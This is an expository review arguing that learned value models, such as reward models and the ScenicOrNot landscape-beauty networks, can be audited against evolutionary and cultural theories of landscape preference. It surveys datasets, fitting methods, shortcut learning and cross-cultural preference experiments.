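# Auditing learned models of human values against domain theory: the case of landscape beauty

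## Value models and the argument for auditing them

A value model is a model trained on human ratings or choices to predict how much people value something. Chatbot developers use value models, which they call reward models, to score candidate answers during training. Geographers use them to estimate the beauty of places that nobody has surveyed. The values are often contested, meaning that people disagree about them and scholars dispute where they come from and what standard should apply. Landscape beauty is one example. Researchers have traced landscape preference to evolution, to culture and to rules that trained experts apply. Several teams have built value models of landscape beauty from a large public set of ratings.

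*Using deep learning to quantify the beauty of outdoor places* (Seresinhe, Preis and Moat, 2017) describes one of these models, a neural network trained on volunteers' ratings of photographs of Great Britain. The researchers kept back a fifth of the photographs and compared the network's predictions for those with the volunteers' scores. The Kendall rank correlation between the two was 0.658. This statistic is the share of all photograph pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.658 means that the network and the volunteers agreed on the order of about 83 pairs in 100, compared with 50 expected from guessing.

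The ratings therefore contain regularities, and the network found some of them, but the figure doesn't show which ones. The network may be responding to what people in Britain find beautiful, or partly to peculiarities of one website's photographs and visitors, which would also help it predict further ratings from that website. A theory audit is a proposed way to find out. It checks a value model's responses against the predictions of domain theories. A domain theory is an account, from the field that studies a value, of what people prefer or should prefer, and why.

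### Where the ratings come from

The ratings come from ScenicOrNot, an online game that the British civic-technology organisation mySociety launched in 2009. According to *The story of ScenicOrNot* (mySociety, 2015), mySociety was building a map of public-transport journey times for people deciding where to live, and wanted to add scenic beauty. Public databases covered house prices and salaries but not scenery, so mySociety asked the public. Visitors to the site scored a series of random photographs in whole numbers from 1 (not scenic) to 10 (very scenic).

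The photographs came from Geograph, a volunteer project that collects geographically representative pictures of Britain and Ireland. According to Geograph's *Academic & Research Image DataSets*, Geograph supplied about a million candidates and the ScenicOrNot project chose among them, aiming for one per square kilometre. The roughly 217,000 chosen photographs cover nearly 95% of the one-kilometre squares in Great Britain. The sample is therefore weighted by land area, and a square of empty moor counts as much as a square of central London.

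The published dataset includes only photographs rated by at least three people. ScenicOrNot's website explains this rule as a guard against abuse and "people with terrible taste". By 2017 there were more than 1.5 million ratings, or about seven per photograph. The published file gives each photograph's location, its individual votes, and their average and variance, but nothing about the anonymous volunteers who voted.

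That gap matters because a value model involves two populations: the rater pool, who supplied the training ratings, and the target population, whose values the model should represent. For a planning decision, the target population might be the residents of a district. ScenicOrNot's rater pool is whoever found the website and kept rating photos. Levering (2024) points out in *Landscape quality assessments using deep learning* that researchers who crowdsource anonymously cannot study the respondents together with their responses.

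Researchers usually treat a photograph's average rating as the correct answer. *TimeSenCLIP* (2025), for instance, uses the averages as "ground-truth labels" in predicting scenicness, the rated beauty of a landscape, from satellite images. But an average hides disagreement. In *Understanding and Mapping Natural Beauty* (2016), Workman, Souvenir and Jacobs trained one network on average ratings and another on individual votes. For 1,413 test photographs, they tested whether the volunteers' votes could plausibly have come from the spread of scores that each network predicted. The votes were plausible for 14.8% of the photographs under the network trained on averages, and for 58.4% under the one trained on individual votes. The two networks predicted the average itself about equally well. A model can therefore be right about the average and badly wrong about how far people agree, which is much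 of what one wants to know about a contested value.

### Features, fitting and testing

Building a model from such data is supervised learning, in which a computer adjusts a formula until its outputs come close to known answers. The inputs are features, which are measurable properties of each photograph. Seresinhe and colleagues first used named features. Existing image-recognition networks estimated the probability that a photograph showed each of 102 attributes, such as "trees", and each of 205 outdoor place types, such as "mountain". The team also included the share of the picture that each of eleven basic colours took up. An elastic net, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, then assigned a weight to every feature. Valleys, coasts and mountains raised the predicted score, while industrial areas, car parks and, more surprisingly, large expanses of grass lowered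 it. This model reached a Kendall correlation of 0.544.

The more accurate network does not use named features. The team took a network trained on about eight million photographs to recognise types of place, changed its last layer to output a scenicness score, and fine-tuned all its layers on the ratings. The correlation rose to 0.658, but the model no longer had a list of weights that a person could read.

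Fitting means choosing the weights that make the predictions least wrong. The simplest model in Levering, Marcos and colleagues (2024), *Prompt-guided and multimodal landscape scenicness assessments with vision-language models*, shows the procedure. A photograph enters as a list of numbers $x$, and the predicted score is

$$\hat{s} = x \cdot w + b,$$

where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ a constant. The error on one photograph is $(s - \hat{s})^2$, with $s$ the volunteers' average. If that average is 6, a prediction of 5 costs 1 and a prediction of 3 costs 9. The computer changes $w$ and $b$ step by step to bring down the total cost over the training photographs.

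A flexible enough model could reduce its total error by memorising its examples, so researchers measure accuracy on photographs not used for fitting. Levering and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the dataset for the final test. They used 85% of the remainder for fitting and 15% for validation, in which versions of a model are compared before the final test. A model fitted on the full training set reached a correlation of 0.651, and one fitted on only 500 photographs reached 0.625. The latter used features from a network already trained on a huge number of captioned internet images. Those features evidently captured most of the information needed to predict the ratings, so the model needed few rated photographs to learn how to combine them.

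### Choices instead of scores

Some datasets record choices between two options. Levering and colleagues describe Place Pulse 2.0, a collection of street scenes for which volunteers saw two images and voted for the more beautiful one. Choosing between two options is easier than scoring each one. For example, someone judging a chatbot's answers may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still say with confidence which of two is better (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

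The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option $i$ a strength score $r_i$ and sets the probability that people choose $i$ over $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Suppose a lake has a score of 2 and a pasture a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people choose the lake with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, about 0.73. Adding 10 to both scores does not change this probability, because only the difference enters the formula. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no natural zero, and it can rank the lake above the pasture without showing whether either is beautiful. To fit the scores, the computer minimizes a total to which each observed choice adds the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. A choice of the lake adds 0.31, and a choice of the pasture adds 1.31.

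The formula assumes that a single score per option can account for every choice. Circular preferences (lake over pasture, pasture over castle, castle over lake) break this assumption. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that fitting the model then produces the nearest set of probabilities that its scores can represent, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores can therefore depend on which pairs the collectors showed people, as well as on what people prefer.

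### Structure, artifacts and the held-out test

Structure is a pattern of preference that holds in the target population beyond the dataset. An artifact is a pattern that comes from how researchers gathered the data and fails outside that dataset. For example, Workman and colleagues found more blue in highly rated ScenicOrNot photographs and more black and grey in poorly rated ones. People may simply like water and clear skies, in which case the pattern is structure. But if Geograph's contributors tended to visit mountains on fine days and photographed suburbs in any weather, some of the blue is an artifact. Artifacts are closely related to what computer scientists call shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) cites a common definition of a shortcut as a feature that gives high accuracy on data from the same source but fails when the source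 changes, and adds that the field has no unified formal definition.

A test on photographs held out at random from the same dataset cannot show whether a model has learned what people find beautiful in landscapes or an artifact of the dataset. The test photographs have the same mix of photographers, weather and raters as the training photographs. If blue goes with high ratings in the training set, it also does in the test set, whatever the reason, so relying on blue raises the model's test score.

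Sometimes nearly all of a model's measured accuracy comes from something other than the ability being tested. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular dataset of real and fake news in which the real articles came from one news agency and the fake ones from other publishers. After Verma removed the obvious giveaways, a simple classifier still scored 0.98 out of 1 on held-out articles, but it barely beat chance at separating true from false claims in an independently built, fact-checked set. A larger neural network beat the simple classifier on the original dataset but did equally poorly on the new one.

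Reward models have a milder form of this problem. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained one with the Bradley-Terry formula on a public set of preference pairs in which length and formatting help to predict the preferred answer. The model chose correctly on 87.6% of test pairs where the correct answer was also the more elaborate one, but on only 42.4%, which is below chance, where the correct answer was the plainer one. A test set with the same mix of pairs as the training data would have hidden this gap in a single respectable average.

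In both cases the artifact helps to predict the labels, so training favours it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A dataset may allow many rules that predict held-out data equally well, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They retrained models while changing only details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Held-out accuracy stayed the same, but behaviour under new conditions varied widely. If every ScenicOrNot photograph with a distant view also had a blue sky, a model could rely on either feature, and testing it on held-out photographs would not show which one it used.

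A model's starting point can also determine what it scores highly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's language model Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The raters cannot have caused this difference. It was present before the models were trained on any ratings, so strictly speaking it is neither structure nor an artifact of the ratings. Landscape models also start from networks trained for other purposes, so the same thing could happen to them.

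Testing a model on a second dataset can expose over-fitting, in which the model learns details peculiar to the first. Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, applied ScenicOrNot models to 1.7 million photographs from Flickr and concluded that the model with the better ScenicOrNot score might owe part of its lead to over-fitting. But the second dataset may contain the same artifacts as the first. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that datasets earlier researchers had used as outside checks on question-answering systems contained the same types of shortcut as the training data.

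### The five premises

Domain theories could provide a different kind of check because their predictions do not come from the ratings used to train the model. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which compare a model's outputs on specially designed inputs with an explicit statement of how the model should behave. In a theory audit, that statement comes from a domain theory.

Seresinhe and colleagues came close to such an audit. Their elastic net gave negative weights to "no horizon" and "open area". They took this to agree with Jay Appleton's theory that people prefer landscapes with prospect, the chance to see far, and refuge, the chance to hide. But they made the comparison after fitting the model, to interpret its weights, whereas an auditor would write down the theory's predictions before the fit.

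The argument that such an audit can distinguish a model of people's values from a model of a dataset has five premises.

1. Domain theories make different predictions about preference. Evolutionary accounts, cultural accounts and expert rules have to disagree about at least some landscapes, so that a model's scores can fit one of them and not another.

2. Artifacts would leave a different pattern from structure. A model that had learned the habits of Geograph's photographers, say, would respond to some landscapes in ways that no theory of the target population's preferences predicts, and an auditor could recognise the difference.

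3. An auditor can read a model's responses in the theories' terms. The theories use concepts such as refuge or a well-kept landscape, whereas a network takes in pixels and puts out a number. There has to be some way to establish that the number went up because of the refuge and not because of something that usually accompanies it.

4. A match or mismatch with theory is evidence about the model. A match has to be more likely if the model has learned structure than if it has learned an artifact, and a mismatch has to count against the model and not only against the theory.

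5. What the model has captured is the value at issue. The ScenicOrNot network predicts the scores that website visitors gave to photographs. In a post for LSE, the London School of Economics, its developers described it as "a new tool that helps us to evaluate how beautiful an area is". The fifth premise licenses the step from the first description to the second.

Someone who rejects the fifth premise but accepts the other four can still draw the weaker conclusion that a model that passes the audit has learned how the target population responds to landscapes. Without the first premise, the audit is impossible, because a model that agreed with one theory would agree with all of them.

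## Evolutionary accounts of landscape preference and their tests

Four of the best-known theories of landscape preference are evolutionary. According to *Landschap Philia* (2025), a review of why people in Western countries find landscapes attractive, all four assume that preferring certain places helped human ancestors survive. People who liked places with food, water and shelter, and disliked barren or dangerous ones, would have left more descendants. The theories differ about which features of a scene attract people, so they differ about what a value model of landscape beauty should respond to.

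### What each theory predicts

The biologist Gordon Orians proposed the savanna hypothesis in 1980. Humans evolved in the grasslands of East Africa, where trees stand far apart and much of the plant growth lies within two metres of the ground, in reach of people and grazing animals. Orians concluded that people everywhere should prefer open grassland with scattered trees. He also predicted that people should find trees with low trunks and broad canopies more attractive, because a low trunk is easier to climb and a broad canopy gives better shelter from sun and rain.

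John Balling and John Falk, who ran an early test of the hypothesis, also predicted that an innate preference should show most clearly in children, because adults have had time to grow attached to the places where they have lived. Synek and Grammer's *Evolutionary Aesthetics*, a project report from the University of Vienna, makes the more general prediction that the less experience people have of their own surroundings, the more they should prefer savanna.

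Jay Appleton's *The Experience of Landscape* (1975) argues that a landscape's appeal depends on what an observer could do there. In his theory, panoramic views and open water count as prospects, and vegetation and caves as refuges. The most attractive scenes offer both, so that a person can "see without being seen". A savanna offers both through its open ground and scattered cover, which is why researchers often cite Appleton and Orians together. A wooded ledge above the sea also offers both, though it looks nothing like a savanna. Appleton thought that the desires for prospect and refuge are inborn but that people acquire tastes for particular ways of satisfying them, so his theory applies to everyone while allowing groups to differ.

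Roger Ulrich argued that people react emotionally to a scene before they consciously think about it. Under his affective theory, natural scenes should immediately produce good feelings, and treeless city scenes should produce bad ones. Because the reaction doesn't require reflection, young children should have it too. The theory mainly concerns the difference between natural and built surroundings, and is less specific about which natural landscapes people like best.

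The environmental psychologists Stephen and Rachel Kaplan based their theory on the human need for information. They proposed that people want both to understand a place and to explore it, and that four properties of a scene help them do so. Coherence is how well the parts of the scene fit together, and repeated elements increase it. Legibility is how easily a person could find their way in and back out. Complexity is how much is going on. Mystery is how strongly the scene suggests that there is more to discover further in, as when a path winds out of sight. Coherence and legibility help people understand a scene, while complexity and mystery encourage them to explore it. None of the four is specific to one type of land, so a forest track and a medieval street could both be high in mystery. Like Ulrich's and Appleton's theories, the Kaplans' applies to people in general and does not predict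 an age at which the preference should be strongest.

### Universal and innate

Discussions of these theories often confuse universal preferences with innate ones. A preference is universal if it holds in every human population, and innate if people develop it without having to learn it from the places, people and pictures around them. Everyone might learn to like fresh water because everyone gets thirsty, and that preference would be universal but not innate. Children might also be born with a preference that experience later changes, so that adults in different places like different things. Falk and Balling (2010), in *Evolutionary Influence on Human Landscape Preference*, claim that humans have an innate preference for savanna and that experience and culture then modify this preference.

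An intermediate position, which psychologists call biologically prepared learning, is that people are born ready to learn to like nature and do so easily, but only if they encounter it. *Biophilia in Italian preschool children* similarly describes biophilia, the supposed human attraction to living things, as hereditary but dependent on experience of nature.

Comparing adults from different populations tests whether a preference is universal, while comparing age groups bears on whether it is innate, though even a four-year-old has had time to learn it. Universality matters more for a theory audit. If the residents of a British district like half-open land, a good model of their values should rate it highly too, whether they inherited the preference or learned it.

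The claim of innateness can also cause trouble for an audit by protecting a theory from contrary evidence. If children's liking for savanna confirms the theory, but adults' indifference to it shows only that experience has changed them, then no adult preference can count against the theory, and the theory predicts nothing about a model trained on adults' ratings.

### Photographs of savanna

In a test published in 1982, Balling and Falk showed people in the eastern United States photographs of five biomes, or major types of natural environment: savanna, tropical rainforest, deciduous forest, coniferous forest and desert. According to Synek and Grammer, the participants came from six age groups (8, 11, 15, 18, 35, and 70 or over), and none had ever been in a tropical savanna. Children under twelve clearly preferred the savanna. Older participants rated it about as highly as the kinds of landscape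 they had grown up with. Every age group liked the desert least. Two photographs of savanna in the dry season scored lower than those of greener savanna.

Balling and Falk's developmental claim predicts this pattern, but other explanations are possible. An eight-year-old who has never been to Africa has probably played in a park, and parks tend to have mown grass and well-spaced trees. Balling and Falk suggested that people build parks this way because they have an innate liking for savanna. Children could equally like savanna because it looks like a park. The low scores for dry savanna fit Orians's reasoning about food and water, but a simple liking for green would also explain them.

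Synek and Grammer looked for the same change with age in Vienna. They showed computer-generated landscapes with three levels of tree density and three mountain heights to 104 children with an average age of 10.8 and 84 with an average age of 15.2, and asked how much they would like to live or take a holiday in each. The younger children preferred few trees and low mountains, while the older ones preferred more trees and higher mountains. Synek and Grammer counted this as a partial replication of Balling and Falk, but noted that the open, flat scenes were also the least complex, so the younger children may have liked simple pictures. Flat land with few trees was also one of the two landscapes that these children knew from around Vienna.

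The strongest evidence for the savanna hypothesis outside the West comes from Nigeria. Falk and Balling showed photographs of the same five biomes to people living in the country's rainforest belt, who overwhelmingly chose savanna as the most desirable place to live. The sample was small, with 80 teenagers and adult students according to *Evidence-based art in the hospital*, a review of research on pictures and patients. One group attended a technical college and came from across the region. The other two were secondary-school pupils, one group from an area of mature rainforest and the other from an area of mangrove forest, and most of these pupils had never experienced any other landscape. Familiarity therefore cannot explain their choice. Schooling might, since all three groups were in education and could have seen savanna in textbooks or films. It's also unclear how well the result fits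 the developmental half of Falk and Balling's claim. If experience modifies the innate preference, teenagers who had lived only in rainforest should have begun to favour rainforest.

Ke-Tsung Han's 2007 experiment with 274 American college students went against the savanna hypothesis. Han used six biomes, adding tundra, and asked about scenic beauty as well as preference. The students rated tundra and coniferous forest highest, and savanna and desert lowest. However, later researchers disagree about whether to call the category described here as savanna "savanna" or "grassland". If its photographs showed grass without trees, their low ratings are not evidence against a theory about grass with scattered trees.

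*The Influence of the Evolutionary Past on the Mind* (2018) reports a larger test in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco. The 321 participants were 189 university students from the city of Recife, 82 residents of a farming village beside semideciduous Atlantic forest, and 50 residents of a national park in the caatinga, a dry region where bushes and sparse trees make the land near their homes look like savanna. Each person rated 14 photographs from 1 to 10, two for each of seven landscapes. Earlier experimenters had used pictures with water or with skies of different blues, either of which might raise a rating by itself, so the researchers chose photographs without water or animals and edited the skies to look more alike. The average ratings were as follows.

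| Landscape | Students in Recife | Caatinga residents | Atlantic forest residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforest | 8.94 | 9.37 | 8.85 |
| Coniferous forest | 8.16 | 8.82 | 8.44 |
| Savanna | 7.41 | 7.55 | 7.46 |
| Tundra | 7.29 | 6.43 | 6.29 |
| Deciduous forest | 7.01 | 7.26 | 6.95 |
| Desert | 6.91 | 6.54 | 5.94 |
| City | 6.65 | 7.44 | 7.32 |

All three groups ranked rainforest first, coniferous forest second and savanna third. None lived in rainforest, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the ranking. The researchers suggest that Brazilian media coverage of the Amazon may have influenced the ratings, but they did not test this. They also write that their findings "conclusively show" that no evolutionary preference for savanna exists. That claim is too strong, because all the participants came from one state of one country, and with only two photographs per landscape, one especially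 attractive picture of rainforest could have determined the order. The results do count against the simple version of the savanna hypothesis, in which people everywhere like savanna best.

These experiments may conflict partly because they asked different questions. Balling and Falk asked people in the United States and Nigeria where they would like to live, and savanna did well. Han asked about beauty and preference, the Brazilian team asked how much people liked each picture, and savanna did worse in both. Orians's theory is about choosing a habitat, so asking where people would like to live is arguably the fairer test. ScenicOrNot's visitors, however, rated how scenic a place looks, and many people find bare mountains beautiful but would not want to live on one.

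### Nature, towns and young children

Adults' preference for natural over urban scenes is much better established than any preference among natural landscapes. *Landschap Philia* cites a review of 21 studies in which preference for natural scenes was more than two-thirds higher than for urban ones. While preparing an experiment, the psychologist Kimberly Meidenbauer had 200 American adults rate photographs from a pool of 375, hoping to assemble natural and urban sets that people liked equally. She could match the sets in the middle of the scale, but she found too few strongly liked urban pictures and too few strongly disliked natural ones to match them at the extremes.

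Ulrich's theory implies that children should share this preference. Meidenbauer and colleagues tested this in *The Gradual Development of the Preference for Natural Environments* (2019), with 239 children aged 4 to 11 and their parents or guardians. They recruited many of the families at a Chicago museum, and the children's homes ranged from small rural towns to big cities. *A tablet-based task for assessing environmental preferences in children and adults* (Meidenbauer, Stenfors and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. In a pilot study, the youngest children tended to use only the two ends of a rating scale, but they could say which pictures they preferred. The researchers therefore showed four photographs at a time on a tablet, and the child dragged them into order between a frowning face and a smiling one. Over ten rounds, each child compared each of ten photographs with every other.

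Because adults like most natural scenes better than most urban ones, a child who chose a lake over a car park might just be picking the more attractive picture. The researchers therefore used natural and urban photographs that a separate group of adults had rated almost equally. In one set, for example, a natural scene averaged 5.30 out of 7 and its urban counterpart averaged 5.29.

The children preferred the urban photographs. The estimated odds ratio was 0.44, meaning roughly that a natural photograph had less than half the odds of an urban one of ranking above any given position in a child's order. The preference weakened steadily with age, and by 11 the children's rankings were closer to adults' but still different. Two additional types of photograph, which the researchers had not matched, showed the same trend, with older children ranking very attractive natural scenes higher and very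 unattractive urban scenes lower than younger children did.

The children's rankings also grew more like those of their own parents. To measure the distance between two people's rankings, the researchers squared the difference in rank for each of the ten photographs, added the squares and took the square root. The average distance was 9.96 between a child and that child's own parent and 13.8 between a child and the other adults, and this gap widened with age. Having more nature near home was associated with a stronger preference for nature only among the 10- and 11-year-olds. Meidenbauer concludes that people probably learn to prefer nature, perhaps with some biological preparation. Marc Berman, the study's senior author, told UChicago News that fondness for nature "is not a given in childhood". *The perception of natural vs. built environments by young children*, a preliminary study of four-year-olds,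 also reports that the children found natural and man-made surroundings similarly fascinating.

The experiment matched townscapes and natural scenes by how much adults liked them, so each pair contained either an unusually attractive townscape or an unusually dull natural scene. It therefore doesn't show that children would choose an ordinary street over an ordinary wood. It also doesn't contradict Balling and Falk, who compared natural landscapes only with each other, since a child might prefer savanna to rainforest and a city square to both. But the result is hard to reconcile with an inborn, immediate attraction to nature that is already at full strength in early childhood.

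Ulrich's account of the emotions has a further problem, because the better mood people report after viewing nature may only be another sign that they like it. Many experimenters have found that people feel better after viewing nature than after viewing a city, but their participants also liked the natural scenes more. Meidenbauer separated the effect of nature from the effect of liking by showing 615 American adults one of six sets of photographs and measuring their mood before and after. Where the natural and urban sets were equally attractive, mood changed by about the same amount. How much a person liked the pictures predicted the change, but whether they showed nature did not. Improved mood therefore can't serve as separate evidence that people are built to respond to nature.

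Meidenbauer also describes an experiment by Van Hedger and colleagues in which people preferred certain sounds when they thought the source was natural, such as birdsong, but not when the sounds seemed artificial. If beliefs about the source change the preference, the response depends partly on thought.

### Coherence, legibility, complexity and mystery

The Kaplans reviewed more than a decade of tests of their four predictors, which are coherence, complexity, legibility and mystery. In each study, the four together helped predict which scenes people preferred. Their individual results differed greatly, as *Landschap Philia* reports. Mystery was the most consistent predictor, and coherence was significant in most of the studies. Legibility was not significant in four studies and lowered preference in another. Complexity significantly raised preference in only one study.

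Other research has found some preference for complexity. *Complexity As Key to Designing Cognitive-Friendly Environments for Older People* cites an experiment in which people judged highly complex natural scenes more beautiful than man-made scenes or abstract art. The researchers measured complexity by fractal dimension, which is higher for images with more detail at finer scales. Synek and Grammer's Viennese teenagers also preferred the more complex landscapes, while the younger children preferred the simpler ones. If people prefer complexity at some ages and simplicity at others, studies that mix age groups could easily find no effect.

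Measurement is part of the difficulty. A computer can calculate fractal dimension, but a person has to judge whether a path looks mysterious or a valley looks legible. *Landschap Philia* notes that applying the four predictors to real landscapes takes considerable interpretation. Two teams could disagree about the theory because they rated mystery differently. People might also be more likely to call a scene mysterious if they already like it.

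The evidence for mystery and coherence is mostly about what people prefer, and the evolutionary explanation goes beyond it. People could enjoy a winding path because curiosity helped their ancestors find food, or because of the stories and paintings they grew up with. This uncertainty matters less for an audit, because the prediction that a hidden bend in a path raises scenicness is the same either way.

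### Seven groups and nine landscapes

Most of the researchers discussed so far tested students, schoolchildren or city dwellers. Early evidence suggested that the choice of participants mattered. In 1967 Joseph Sonnenfeld compared Inuit students and teachers from three Alaskan villages with non-indigenous people working in the Arctic and students in Delaware. The non-indigenous groups liked rugged land and vegetation more than the Inuit groups did, and preferences also differed between the Inuit villages.

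Hägerhäll, Ode Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Do Humans Really Prefer Semi-open Natural Landscapes?*, made the broadest comparison. The team combined landscape researchers with linguists who had long worked in the communities involved. They tested 140 people in seven groups of between 15 and 25. Five groups were indigenous and mainly rural:

- the Jahai, rainforest foragers of the Malay Peninsula, many of whom now live in government-sponsored villages;
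- the Lokono of Suriname, whose villages stand between forest and savanna;
- the Makalero of East Timor, who farm in wooded mountains;
- the Makasae, also of East Timor, whom the researchers interviewed in and around the town of Baucau;
- the Wayuu of Colombia, most of whom herd goats in semi-desert.

The other two groups were Swedish university students, one studying landscape architecture and the other mainly linguistics and speech therapy.

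The researchers used images of one virtual landscape instead of photographs. They varied only the height of its hills and the density of its vegetation, each at three levels, which gave nine images with the same viewpoint, light, ground texture and plant species. A savanna photograph differs from a rainforest photograph in all these ways at once, so a preference for one doesn't show which difference caused it. With the nine controlled images, any consistent difference in choices has to come from hill height, vegetation density or a combination of the two.

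The nine images made 36 pairs, and for each pair a researcher asked the participant which of the two environments they would prefer to live in. The linguists worded this question carefully because "live" does not translate neatly. Swedish has one verb for being alive and another for having one's home somewhere, and in Makasae the translator had to ask about building a house. Until recently, the Jahai put up camps for a few months at most, so the researchers could not assume that a home was permanent. After the 36 choices, participants picked the image that most resembled the landscape where they had grown up.

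Most people's choices were partly circular. The researchers handled this with the Bradley-Terry model. They broke down the strength score $r_{ij}$ of the image with vegetation density $i$ and relief $j$ as

$$r_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + (\alpha\beta)_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the vegetation and $\beta_j$ the effect of the relief. The last term is an interaction, which allows the effect of vegetation to depend on the relief. If it is zero, adding trees changes the score by the same amount on a plain as in the hills.

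All five indigenous groups preferred the densest vegetation, although the theories of Orians, Appleton and the Kaplans suggest that every group should prefer a moderately open landscape. The indigenous groups also generally preferred flatter land, and their choices showed no significant interaction between vegetation and relief. Both Swedish groups most often chose the image in the centre of the grid, with medium vegetation on medium hills, and their choices did show an interaction. The preference for half-open land was statistically significant only among the landscape architecture students. The other students leaned somewhat more towards dense vegetation and, unlike the landscape architecture students, also liked the image with the densest vegetation on the highest hills.

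The only group that significantly confirmed the theory, landscape architecture students in their fourth or fifth year, had already studied it, since their courses included environmental psychology. They may have given textbook answers, but people who already like open landscapes may also be more likely to choose the profession. In Norway, Mari Tveit found in 2009 that openness predicted the preferences of students in landscape professions but not those of the general public. Hägerhäll and colleagues raise the further possibility that students, who are used to surveys, may pick the balanced image in the middle when pictures vary along two scales. In that case, students preferred the central image because of its position in the set, and a different set of nine would have produced a different favourite.

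The researchers also checked how often people's favorite image was the one that most resembled their childhood surroundings. If the two choices were independent and spread evenly across the images, they would match about one time in nine, or 11%. They matched for 50 to 60% of participants among the Lokono, Makasae and Jahai, around 15% among the Makalero and Wayuu, and below 10% among the Swedes. In groups this small, one or two people can account for the difference between 10% and 15%, so only the three high figures stand out. They suggest that familiarity influences preference in some populations. Familiarity does not easily explain the choices of the Wayuu, who come mostly from dry country with sparse vegetation but preferred the densest vegetation on offer. The Lokono result is relevant to the savanna hypothesis because they live beside both savanna and dense forest, and they preferred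 dense vegetation.

Hägerhäll and colleagues used small, non-random samples that they could not balance for age, gender, education or urban residence. The Western groups differed from the indigenous groups in several of these respects at once. All five indigenous groups live in the tropics and both Western groups in southern Sweden, so it is impossible to tell whether culture, schooling, climate or livelihood explains their different preferences. The researchers say that their results do not support an innate preference for semi-open land, but that any general claim about a preference for dense forest would require studying more communities in more kinds of environment.

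Falk and Balling also asked people in the tropics, in Nigeria, where they would like to live, and got the opposite answer to Hägerhäll's. The Nigerian participants were all pupils or students, and they were looking at photographs of real biomes, in which savanna could have suggested dry ground, farmland or easier travel as well as openness. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. Hägerhäll's images control better for what people were responding to, and her participants came from a much wider range of societies, so her results should carry more weight on whether a preference for openness is universal. They are enough to reject a strong universal claim, because a universal preference has to appear in every group and this one failed to appear in five of the seven.

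### Predictions firm enough for an audit

A prediction is useful in an audit if it refers to something visible, if the target population is likely to share the preference, and if it concerns the same response that the model predicts. Few evolutionary predictions meet all three conditions.

Western adults, at least, fairly consistently prefer natural scenes to built ones. An auditor could reasonably expect a model of British scenicness to score woods above car parks, and should worry if it didn't. A preference for water is another reasonable thing to test. Appleton counts water as a prospect, and Ulrich's theory predicts that people will like it as part of nature. *Evidence-based art in the hospital* cites an experiment in which 68 adults preferred views with water whether the rest of the picture was natural or built. The dislike of desert is fairly consistent too. Desert came last at every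 age in Balling and Falk's study and near the bottom for Han's students, and all three Brazilian groups placed it among their two lowest landscapes. Britain has no deserts, however, so testing a model trained on ScenicOrNot for this dislike would require pictures unlike anything in its training data.

These predictions are safe partly because they are easy to satisfy. A model could satisfy them by adding points for green and blue. They can expose a badly faulty model, but they will rarely distinguish a good model from one that has learned an artifact.

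Mystery and coherence are more demanding, and the Kaplans' review gives them reasonable support. An auditor could use both if independent judges first agreed on which scenes had more of each. Orians's prediction about tree shape is also worth including. *The Influence of the Evolutionary Past on the Mind* cites research in Zimbabwe, South Africa, Estonia, Italy, Switzerland and the United States in which people preferred trees with broad crowns and branched trunks. This preference has been found in a wider range of countries than the preference for savanna landscapes, though people who like a tree may not like the view it stands in. The evidence for legibility and complexity is too mixed to fault a model for departing from either. The evidence for refuge is weaker still, since *Landschap Philia* reports that people generally regard refuges negatively.

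The last prediction, and the best known, is that people prefer half-open landscapes. It is precise and easy to show in a picture, but it conflicts with what many people prefer. A model that scored dense woodland above scattered trees would contradict Orians's prediction but match the preferences of the Jahai, the Lokono, the Makalero, the Makasae, the Wayuu and 321 Brazilians. An auditor could count those scores against the model only after establishing that its target population likes half-open land, and findings from Swedish students and American children do not establish this for the British public. Balling and Falk's version, in which the preference is strongest before the age of twelve, cannot be tested on a model trained on ScenicOrNot, because the dataset does not record voters' ages.

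## Cultural accounts and expert rules

The Swedish landscape architecture students who preferred half-open land in Hägerhäll's experiment may have learned to like it. According to cultural accounts, people acquire their taste in landscape from the art, religion and work of the society they grow up in, and from the places they know well. Expert rules are a different kind of domain theory. Trained assessors use them to grade a landscape by its visible features, regardless of why people like it, so an auditor can't treat them as a rival explanation of preference.

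### Paintings, parks and mountains

According to *Landscape quality* (Davoudi and Brooks, 2019), a review of evidence for the British government, English speakers took the word "landscape" from a Dutch term for a type of painting. It first meant a picture of inland scenery, and later a real view that a person could take in at a glance from one spot. In the eighteenth century, fashionable British travellers judged real scenery by how well it would look in a painting, a taste that became known as the picturesque. *Landschap Philia* points out that the earlier pastoral paintings of Claude Lorrain and Nicolas Poussin look much like savanna. Capability Brown's English parks and later municipal parks do too.

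Balling and Falk attributed such parks to an innate liking for savanna, whereas on the cultural account the parks and pictures create the liking. Both explanations predict that British raters will like parkland, so a model's high scores for parkland don't favor either one. The predictions differ for people who grew up without this tradition, such as Hägerhäll's five indigenous groups, whose preference for dense vegetation fits the cultural account better.

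The picturesque also includes tastes we would not expect from an evolved preference for good habitat. Davoudi and Brooks cite a 1972 study in which members of the public rated diseased trees as more picturesque than healthy ones. A dying tree is a poor sign of fertile land, but its broken outline can look good in a picture.

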